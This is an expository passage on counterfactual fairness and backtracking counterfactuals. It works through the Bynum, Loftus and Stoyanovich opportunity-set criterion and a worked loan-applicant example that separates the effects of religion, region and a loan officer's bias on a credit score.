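A person has C = 1, A = 2 and Y = 2, so U_C = 1, U_A = 1 and U_Y = −1. Setting A to 3 by intervention leaves C at 1 and gives Y = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, A is 3 because C, U_A or both were different. If only U_A was higher, Y is again 3. If only C was higher, at 2, Y is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If C and U_A were each 1.5, Y is 3.5.

To backtrack from a different A, the analyst needs to know A's equation and choose a rule for how likely each alternative past is. An intervention requires neither, because it discards A's equation. Backtracking therefore requires more knowledge of A's ancestors than counterfactual fairness does.

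In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) hold the protected attribute A fixed. They imagine a different decision and ask what could explain it for the person as they are. This avoids much of the difficulty with counterfactuals about race, because nobody has to imagine changing a person's race while leaving the rest of society unchanged.

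In the basic version of the method, the analyst separates the background variables a person could change from those they could not. The analyst redraws the changeable ones at random, keeps the cases that lead to the other decision, and examines an "opportunity set" of variables in those cases, such as the person's qualifications. One criterion requires these variables to have the same distribution for the individual as for the population, for each possible decision.

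For example, suppose an employer hires everyone in the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. The groups are equally large, and half of each is qualified. A minority applicant is qualified in 100% of the redraws in which they get the job, compared with 50% for a majority applicant and 67% for the whole population. The employer fails the audit because the minority applicant has fewer ways to get the job.

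This method requires a full causal model of the qualifications and the decision, but not a complete list of A's ancestors. The changeable background variables must also be independent of the unchangeable ones, so an ancestor such as region of birth must be included among the unchangeable variables if it also affects schooling. If the analyst overlooks region and treats all differences in schooling as changeable, the redraws will give a southerner opportunities that only northerners had.

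Bynum and colleagues simulated a hiring process in which unequal circumstances had already given one age group better qualifications. No predictor satisfied their criterion, not even random guessing. They got the same result with the law school data when they counted LSAT scores as part of a student's opportunities. They conclude that fairness in such cases would require changing the process that produced the imbalance. If the analyst considers the imbalance acceptable and leaves those qualifications out of the opportunity set, some predictors satisfy the criterion.

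### One loan applicant

Return to the invented country, with a new lender. Let H be 1 for people born in the north and 0 for people born in the south, and let E be years of schooling:

E = 10 + 2H + A + U

Schools give people with A = 0 one year less than people with A = 1, and southerners two years less than northerners. U covers everything else and is independent of religion and region. The lender's score is

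5E + 4P + 3C

where P is 1 if the loan officer believes that A = 1, and C is 1 if the name suggests a well-off family. The lender approves scores of at least 60.

A southern woman with A = 0 has 11 years of schooling, so her U is 1. The officer perceives her religion correctly, and her name does not suggest wealth. She scores 55 and does not get the loan.

| Question | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
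| What if the officer had perceived the other religion? | P | 59, rejected |
| What if she had a typical name from the other group, which also suggests wealth? | P and C | 62, approved |
| What if she had been of the other religion? | A, and with it E and P | 64, approved |
| What would explain an approval with her religion and region unchanged? | U | one more year of schooling |

The third row is the comparison used in counterfactual fairness. It assumes that her family would have been no richer, so her name would still not have suggested wealth.

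The perceived-religion audit detects the officer's 4-point bias but misses the year of schooling that she lost because of her religion. Losing that year lowers her score by 5 points, more than the officer's bias does. The name swap also misses the lost schooling, and its result includes 3 points that come from a preference about class.

Counterfactual fairness includes the lost year but leaves out the disadvantage of being born in the south, which lowers her score by 10 points. Southerners of both religions share that disadvantage, but most of them have A = 0. A backtracking counterfactual that starts from a different religion could include it. If she had the other religion because she had been born in the north, she would have had 14 years of schooling and a score of 74.

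Bynum and colleagues' approach captures the combined effect of religion and region. To get the loan, this applicant needs a U of at least 2. With the same name signal, a southerner with A = 1 needs only 0.2, and a northerner with A = 1 needs −1.8. These figures measure how unequal the applicants' chances were, but not how much of the inequality the lender caused.

Their criterion can also miss open discrimination by a lender. Suppose schooling had the same distribution in both religious groups, and a lender ignored it, approving 80% of people with A = 1 and 40% of people with A = 0 by lottery. Schooling would then have the same distribution among approved and rejected applicants of both religions, so the lender would pass with schooling as the opportunity set.
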